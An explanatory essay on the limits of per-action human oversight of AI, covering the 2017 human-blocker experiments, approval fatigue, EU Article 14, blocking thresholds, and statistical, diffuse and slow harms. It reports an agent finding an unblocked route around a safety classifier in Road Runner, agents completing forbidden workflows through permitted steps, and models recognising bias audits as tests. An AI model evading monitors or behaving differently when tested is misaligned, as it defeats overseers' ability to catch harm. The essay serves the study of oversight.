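# Oversight for AI Harms That Give No Visible Warning

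## How a human blocker works and what it assumes

A human blocker is a person who sees each action an AI system proposes and can stop it before it takes effect. This kind of oversight is one of the oldest safeguards for automated machinery. A safety driver in a self-driving car, for example, takes over when the software misjudges a junction. A programmer using an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) reads each command the agent proposes to run and clicks to allow or refuse it.

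A human blocker suits dangers that are visible at the moment of action, like a pedestrian in front of a car. Other harms give the blocker nothing to react to, because they may appear only in the statistics of many thousands of decisions, or only years later. Drug regulators, fraud investigators and the maintainers of shared software have dealt with such harms for decades, mostly by means other than a human blocker. Which harms a blocker can prevent depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. A 2017 research project made most of them explicit, because it turned the blocker's job into an algorithm.

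### The 2017 scheme, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. This is a problem when errors are dangerous, because the agent must make an error, usually many times, before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe, and proposed placing a person between the agent and its surroundings.

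At every time step, the person sees the state of the environment, s, and the agent's proposed action, a. If the action is acceptable, it passes through. If it is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe action, a*, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward the blocked action would have earned. The software stores each pair (s, a) with a label for whether the person blocked the action. Once there are enough labels, the researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to imitate the person's decisions. When the classifier does well on examples kept out of its training, it takes over the blocking from the person.

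Letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless move, so the researchers tuned the classifier for caution. It scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. The researchers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

A human blocker is appealing partly because the person needs less skill than the agent. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders, the scheme's first author, observed that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. For example, a passenger who cannot drive can still warn the driver that the car is heading for a wall.

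### What happened in the Atari games

The tests, now mainly of historical interest, used three Atari video games. Because nothing in these games is truly catastrophic, the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent, watching every frame of the slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. The classifier then took over at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

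Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under the scheme, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but they still occurred.

The blocker had to stay because penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes. A comparison agent received a heavy penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked its moves, and its catastrophe rate never settled at zero. In Pong, the cause was forgetting, since an agent that has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone stops experiencing how bad the zone is. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

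The failure in Road Runner was more instructive. Agents in that game tend to discover that dying at the right moment on level one lets them replay it, which earns more points than playing level two. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual ways of dying, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way through trial and error alone, though nobody had built it to deceive. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The classifier presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting their mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

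The scheme's other weakness was labour. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe. In Pong t was 0.8 seconds and N was 120. The novice agent blundered so often that ρ was only 166, and the product comes to a little over four hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the zone, ρ rises to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent pre-trained to that level, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching, day and night, to teach the classifier one very simple rule. The estimate for a more varied game, Montezuma's Revenge, was at least a year. Later techniques can shrink N, but the role of ρ has nothing to do with Atari: the rarer the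 harm, the more harmless cases a person must sit through to meet one.

### Harm that someone can still avoid at the last moment

The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that were all *locally avoidable*, meaning that a change of action just before the harm was enough to prevent it. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong often can't be avoided this way, because the decisive error lies hundreds of frames back and no move will help once the ball is about to pass. Saunders and colleagues therefore did not count lost points as catastrophes. Their overseers only had to recognize imminent danger and supply a move that averted it.

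The record of zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders therefore applies to dangers that can be seen approaching. The paper's introduction goes further, suggesting that real-time human monitoring could have stopped Microsoft's chatbot Tay from posting thousands of offensive messages and Facebook's news-sharing algorithms from giving disinformation a platform during the 2016 US election. This is plausible for Tay, since a monitor could see that a message was offensive before it was posted. The suggestion seems to fit the Facebook case poorly. A moderator looking at one recommended story would have seen only that story, which may have been false, while much of the damage presumably came from what the algorithms spread across millions of feeds.

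This is easy to miss because the scheme defines a catastrophic action as whatever the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, so an action that does great damage but looks fine to the overseer does not count. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the point in 2016 with a more abstract model, in which an oracle judges records of an agent's observations and actions and marks the catastrophic ones. Developers may consult the oracle as often as they like in training, but never during live operation, when there is no time to ask. A person can act as the oracle for a weak system, but Christiano noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He suggested a judge made up of people and AI together, more competent than the system being trained. How to build one was an open problem and largely still is.

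### Approval prompts and Article 14

Blocking one action at a time remains a common safeguard for AI agents. For example, the programming agent Claude Code used to ask for its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the agent's maker, Anthropic, identifies approval fatigue as the weakness of that default. People click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

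How much attention human reviewers lose is now fairly clear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, and the experimenters replaced one permission prompt in each with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800 and the human alone stopped 6, while 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, but users in real sessions also approve 97% of the prompts they see.

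Since August 2026, Anthropic has used the classifier in place of the person by default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. This replacement was the last step of the 2017 scheme, except that the classifier now does better than the people it replaces. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

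European law gives the human blocker a larger role. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any high-risk AI system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

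None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring theirs into line. The delay is partly due to the European standards bodies missing two deadlines for the technical standards companies were to rely on, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The powers in Article 14 mostly concern a single output or moment of operation, except for the duty to watch for anomalies, which someone could carry out on aggregated records.

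### A tired reviewer and a reviewer with nothing to see

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) set out to derive general conditions for a human overseer to be effective, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the four that resulted: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change what happens, know the relevant facts, be in a state to act on them, and want to reduce the risk. The testers who approved dangerous commands had the power and the facts, but probably lacked self-control, in the sense of attention. Most of them approved the command even early in a session, and refusals became rarer still after fifty or more prompts.

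A reviewer without epistemic access has a different problem, and discussions of "human in the loop" often confuse the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by treating monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that point to trouble. The cues must first be available to the overseer, who must then detect them and interpret them correctly. Fatigue, haste or a cluttered screen can prevent detection. Rest and better screens help with detection, and training helps with both detection and interpretation, but none of these helps if the cue is missing.

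Both failures appear in reports of real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents working on users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports evidently involved both). For example, a request to run the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer who sees only the command has no grounds for refusing it.

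This reviewer could open the script, and a prompt that showed a command's effects instead of its text would supply some of the missing information. In other cases the information takes more work to get. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with agents whose actions are each permissible but together complete something forbidden. A reviewer who approves one action at a time cannot see the pattern, and a reviewer with a full log can see it only by reconstructing it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, find the same difficulty in police work, where officers may have to check a summary or assessment that a language model wrote. To spot an error, the officer must already know the right analysis or derive it independently, which repeats the work the system was meant to save. In all these examples a reviewer could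 get the evidence with enough effort, but for other harms no evidence exists when the decision is made.

Fatigue also does harm after the session ends, because approvals leave a record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and is weak evidence of what people prefer. Asking users to write their own rules in advance does not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote rules that sent certain kinds of action back to them for a decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out for these users, they had personally approved 133. If developers then train a classifier on such decisions, as in the 2017 scheme, it learns to repeat the inattentive approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents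 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as a feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. Road Runner had already shown on a small scale how much label quality matters, when twenty minutes of label corrections made a twentyfold difference.

### When blocking pays

Suppose the reviewer is alert and unhurried and means well. When should this person block? Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the reviewer can see. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs and c the cost of a block, such as a delay or a useful answer that somebody does not get. Permitting the action costs pL on average, and blocking it costs c. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

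P(harm | what is seen) > c / L

If a system causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 uses, with a loss of 5,000 for each harm and a cost of 1 for each block, both in the same unit, then the threshold for blocking, c/L, is 1 in 5,000. Before the reviewer has looked at anything, the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, which is half the threshold, so a block is justified only if something the reviewer sees at least doubles that probability.

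The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a visible feature indicates harm. It is the feature's frequency in harmful cases divided by its frequency in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the feature equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. Here the odds must rise from 1:9,999 to more than 1:4,999, so a ratio of just over 2 is the minimum needed.

Two invented features illustrate the difference. Suppose the system runs 10 million times, which without blocking would lead to about 1,000 harms and a loss of 5 million. Suppose also that 60% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones contact an unfamiliar server, a likelihood ratio of 60. A reviewer who blocks every action with this feature prevents 600 harms with roughly 100,000 blocks, and the total loss falls to about 2.1 million. Now suppose the only visible feature is an unusually long command, present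 in 15% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of 1.5. Blocking every action with this feature would prevent 150 harms, avoiding a loss of 750,000, but the roughly one million blocks would add a loss of 1 million, so the reviewer does better to ignore the feature.

If no visible feature, alone or in combination, gets above 2, the best policy is to permit everything. The 10 million uses then cause about 1,000 harms, even though every approval was correct under the rule. The same actions would go ahead if the reviewers were better rested or if there were no reviewers.

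The result depends on the stakes. For rare harms, the ratio needed to justify a block is about c divided by the base rate times L. With a loss of 20,000 per harm, the average loss per use would be 2, twice the loss from a block, so a reviewer with nothing to go on should block everything, which amounts to not using the system. Without informative features, then, case-by-case review reduces to a single decision about whether to use the system. The rule also ignores the time and effort of review. At the Pong overseers' 0.8 seconds per observation, 10 million observations would take 93 days without a break.

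Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. The ratio of these rates, about 4.5, suggests that even a tired or bored reviewer's refusal is some evidence that an action is dangerous, though the ratio is very rough because the two figures come from different groups of people. When harmful and harmless actions look alike, even an alert reviewer refuses both at the same rate, so the ratio is 1.

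### Five classes of harm that defeat the rule

A *statistical harm* shows up as a changed rate across many cases, but nobody can identify it in any single case. For example, a biased hiring algorithm might reject qualified women somewhat more often than equally qualified men. Each rejection would still have a believable reason, because many qualified men are rejected too, so a reviewer who checks one file can't tell a wrongful rejection from an ordinary one.

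With a *diffuse harm*, L is small because the harm is spread over so many people that each share is too small to notice. Suppose a billing agent rounds every payment up by two cents. Over 500 million payments, it takes $10 million from its customers. If stopping a payment costs $1, the threshold c/L is 50. No probability can exceed 1, so even a reviewer who is certain of the overcharge should let each payment go. Correcting the rounding once would be cheap, but a blocker doesn't have that option.

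*Slow harms* build up through repeated use, with no single step that causes them. A doctor who lets a program find the suspicious spots on every scan may gradually lose the skill of finding them unaided, even though each use is sensible by itself. The rule applies to each use separately, so it doesn't account for a loss that builds up over many uses.

A *hindsight-only harm* is one that people could recognize only with knowledge gained after the action. Doctors who prescribed the painkiller Vioxx in its first years could see the drug's name on the prescription form, but they didn't know its likelihood ratio as a warning sign because nobody had yet established how much the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Reviewers of AI systems are in the same position whenever a dangerous pattern is new.

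A *concealed harm* has signs, but someone has deliberately hidden them from the reviewer. Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud, sent his clients statements of trades that had never taken place. Whoever hides a harm studies what the reviewer looks for and makes the harmful case resemble the harmless ones until the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Concealment also makes past performance a poor guide, because a feature that exposed the last attempt will probably be absent from the next. The Road Runner agent reached a similar result without intending to, by trying moves until one got through.

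A harm may belong to several of these classes. Vioxx was also a statistical harm, because heart attacks are common among older patients and a doctor who saw one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. If the operator of the imaginary billing agent also falsified the receipts, the harm would be both diffuse and concealed. Accurate receipts would end the concealment, but the harm would still be diffuse, because each customer would have lost only two cents.

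## Harms that appear only across many cases

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time will miss both statistical and diffuse harms. One person can still lose a job because of a statistical harm, whereas a diffuse harm affects many people, each only slightly.

### A two-point gap in a screening tool

Suppose a tool that screens job applications passes 10% of applicants from group A and 8% of equally qualified applicants from group B. A careful reviewer checks 50 files chosen at random from each group. On average, the reviewer will find five passes in group A and four in group B, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of nearly three. In about 43% of such samples, group B will have at least as many passes as group A.

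Reading each file more closely doesn't help much. Of every 100 applicants from group B, the tool rejects 92, but at group A's rate it would reject 90. If the bias only turns passes into rejections, about 2 of those 92 rejections are wrongful, and nothing in the files shows which two. Under the blocking rule, overriding every rejection makes sense only if a wrongful rejection is more than 46 times as bad as an override.

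To work out how many files would reveal the gap, a statistician first chooses two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that if there is no gap, the test will report one 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the test will find it 80% of the time. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide. With n files per group and pass rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. Solving for n gives

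n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 files per group

By the time the tool has processed 3,200 applications from each group, it has turned down about 64 people from group B whom it would have passed at group A's rate. An employer with 100 applications a month from each group would wait 32 months for that much data and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed, so detecting a difference between pass rates of 10% and 9% takes about 13,500 per group.

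### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known real case comes from American hospitals. Many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the help is expensive, they use commercial software to predict who needs it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these programs at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outsiders, they had access to the program's inputs and scores, and to the patients' later health records. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

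The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra care, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same scores. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

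The program did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. This was a reasonable choice and standard in the industry, since sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers such as transport and work demands, and to mistrust and discrimination in the health system. The program therefore predicted costs accurately but underestimated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients.

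No single score looked wrong, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A doctor who compared a score with the patient's chart might have seen five chronic conditions, but some White patients with five conditions presumably had the same score. The error was a difference between the two groups' average health at the same score, which no individual patient's chart shows.

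### Language models and the same résumé under two names

Auditors of hiring software have an advantage over the hospital researchers because they can invent applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each of 14 large language models to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked it to decide yes or no on a phone interview.

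GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave a positive answer for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding names, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap.

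Even a reviewer who saw both versions of an application side by side would have had little evidence of bias. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it preferred the White-sounding name 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times, so a reviewer who saw one of these mismatches would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing one that favored the Black-sounding name. Pairing does make the test more efficient, though. With the same error rates as in the screening example, roughly 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap like this one.

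A second audit gives reason for caution about claims of bias in newer models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of its 36 preplanned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black-sounding and White-sounding names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The order of the candidates in a list affected their ranking about as much as any demographic difference did.

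Vohra and Ravikiran also found that one common kind of audit reveals almost nothing. When asked to rank copies of one application under four different names, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of open-ended answers and in every multiple-choice answer. Gao and colleagues showed the models one candidate at a time, which probably made their test harder to recognize, and they used thousands of postings, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles in each field. Together, the two audits suggest that name-based racial gaps in recent models are mostly around a point or less and may go in either direction. An employer would need well over ten thousand ordinary files per group to detect gaps of that size.

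### Whether reviewers correct biased advice

According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review would help if reviewers tended to resist biased recommendations, even without knowing they were biased.

The doctors in the hospital study had the chance to do so, because they saw information from each patient's records and made many of the enrolment decisions themselves. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The records therefore contained useful information about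 who was sicker, but doctors deciding about one patient at a time used little of it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers under controlled conditions. They recruited 575 people online and, after exclusions, analysed 1,526 screening tasks completed by 528 of them. In each task, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, included to help disguise the study's purpose. An attentive participant would reject the decoy and so had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

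With no AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. They chose a White majority about 90% of the time when the simulated AI recommended only the White candidates for high-status jobs, and 9% of the time when it recommended only candidates from the other group. When the researchers used milder biases, with rates taken from real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

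These participants were not professional recruiters, and four minutes is a short time. But more time might not have helped, because the four main candidates were about equally good and following the AI made no single choice worse. Professionals do not seem much better at noticing bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. According to the European Commission, participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

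Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did somewhat better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs and measured the ratio of a woman's chance of selection to a man's, where 1 means parity. On jobs where recruiters consulted the software's suggestions, contacting its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 0.79 for the candidates recruiters actually picked from its list and 0.88 for those they then found through their own searches. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, so 1 is not necessarily the right figure for every job, but the recruiters' selections were clearly closer to parity than the software's.

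This change was probably a by-product of the reviewers reading CVs and searching for themselves. They did not see candidates' names, photos or recorded gender, so they could hardly have been spotting discrimination in particular cases. Human review can reduce a statistical harm in this way when reviewers form their own judgement of the candidates, but nobody learns from it that the harm existed.

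### Rents set with shared software

In the hiring examples, one group's results show roughly how the other group would have fared without the bias. Diffuse harms often allow no such comparison, because they affect everyone in the market.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its products help set the rent for at least 10% of US rental homes, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Critics argue that landlords who use the same software can end up raising rents together, as a cartel would, without speaking to each other. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that this cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, which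 implies roughly 4.5 million homes.

That total is an estimate from a model, not a sum of individual renters' recorded losses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the Council's economists first estimated how strongly demand would respond if all the homes priced by the same software became more expensive together. Tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives in that case, so landlords acting as a group can charge more. For each metropolitan area, the economists then modelled the rents that landlords using the same software would charge if they maximized their profits as a group, and the rents they would charge if each maximized its own. The difference between the two was the cost to renters.

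The $3.8 billion therefore estimates what coordinated pricing would cost, and it depends on the assumption that landlords did in effect coordinate. The US Department of Justice alleged in an August 2024 antitrust suit that RealPage's software let them do so. According to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025), RealPage said that the Council had never contacted it and that the report was "riddled with flawed assumptions". The dispute is hard to settle from rents alone, because they don't show what landlords would have charged if they had competed.

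A rent that is $70 a month too high is harder to notice than $70 missing from a bank account, because it looks like any other rent, and neighbouring buildings may be no cheaper if their landlords use the same software. Even a tenant who suspected an overcharge would have little reason to act alone, since $840 a year would not pay for a lawyer and an economist to prove it. A property manager who approves each recommended rent is nominally there to block bad ones, but works for the landlord, who gains from the higher price. Oversight that depends on complaints or incident reports will tend to miss harms of this kind.

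### When aggregate statistics are enough

All of these harms came to light, mostly through statistics, so they can be detected in principle. Anyone with enough correctly labelled decisions can find a two-point gap that no reviewer would see. But it is hard to get the decisions and the labels, and to get them early enough.

In the screening example, the evidence arrives only after about 64 people have lost their chance of an interview. Sequential tests of the kind used in drug safety can shorten the wait, but they still depend on counting people who have been harmed. Audits with invented applicants avoid this problem and are probably the best option for tools that read names and résumés. But they would have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm. Race was not among its inputs, so changing a patient's race would not have changed any score. The bias came from the relationship between race,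 illness and spending among real patients, so it could be found only in real patients' records.

Those records also have to include people's group membership, and organizations sometimes stop collecting it for good reasons. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, using about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender earlier. The method was over 99% accurate where it gave an answer, but it depended on data from before the change. Race and disability would be much harder to guess from a first name. Hiding a characteristic from reviewers can therefore also hide it from auditors, unless the organization stores it separately.

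Outcomes are even harder to work with. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers eventually hired, and 71% of the people its recruiters contacted never replied. The hospital had outcome data, but the result of an audit depended on which outcome was used. The algorithm looked fair when its scores were compared with costs, the target its developers had chosen, so an auditor who checked only that target would have approved it. The bias appeared only when researchers compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

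Even complete data don't help if nobody makes the comparison. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found that few laws did so. The maker of the hospital algorithm seems to have already had the necessary data. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without anyone reviewing individual patients' scores.

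## Harms that build up slowly

An audit like the one that exposed the hospital algorithm checks a system's outputs for errors. A slow harm can occur even if every output is correct, because the harm is a change in the people or institutions that use the system.

Suppose an image-reading program saves a doctor five minutes per scan, and each use lowers the doctor's chance of spotting a tumour without it by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody would switch the program off for one scan to avoid that loss, but after 1,000 scans the chance has fallen by 10 points. The loss may also speed up, since a doctor who feels less sure of a scan will rely on the program more and practise less. A hospital that compares each month with the one before may never notice, because at 80 scans a month the chance falls by 0.8 points, which is easily mistaken for normal variation. The lower figure then becomes the baseline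 for the next month.

Small repeated steps can also build skill, so measurement is the only way to tell whether they are adding up to a harm. Few such measurements exist so far for professional skill, and they disagree with each other.

### Fading judgement in a cancer clinic

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year after their hospital system introduced a commercial program that drafts radiation treatment plans. A plan determines how much radiation reaches the tumour and the healthy tissue around it. The researchers worked with 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who design the plans) and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

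The program succeeded on the hospital's measures, which were speed and plan quality. Planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, and one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. The figures did not show how the program was affecting staff. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." A physicist said the suggestions had all started to look right to him, even the imperfect ones. A dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the program's suggestion.

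By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the program, the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this demonstrable deskilling, which seems too strong, because the exercise was informal and very small and the rest of the evidence is clinicians' self-reports. Self-reports could also understate the loss of skill, since earlier research cited in the paper found that people can lose skill with AI assistance while believing they are improving.

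A few participants took precautions of their own. One made at least one plan a week without the program. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed the program's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. If somebody wrote the guesses down, the hospital would also have a record of unaided judgement, which it otherwise lacked.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did measure unaided performance. It looked at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The software then ran on some days and not on others. The study compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate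 is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

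No doctor could have seen a change of this size in their own results. Detecting it reliably takes about 820 examinations before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards, by the sample-size formula used for the screening tool. The average doctor in the study contributed 42 in the first three months. At that pace, a doctor would need nearly five years for each period.

The study was observational, and other things changed along with the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the lower rate. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience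 could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. Doctors inspect the bowel during withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how much they find.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software was introduced. They acknowledged that the centres with the highest starting detection rates had the largest falls, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

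Another figure from the study also gives reason to doubt that lost skill was the only change. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived, though the gap was not statistically significant. If only their skill had changed, switching the software on should have made up for much of the loss. Perhaps the doctors had come to look less carefully even with the software running, or perhaps the new patients or the faster pace lowered detection with or without the software.

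A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

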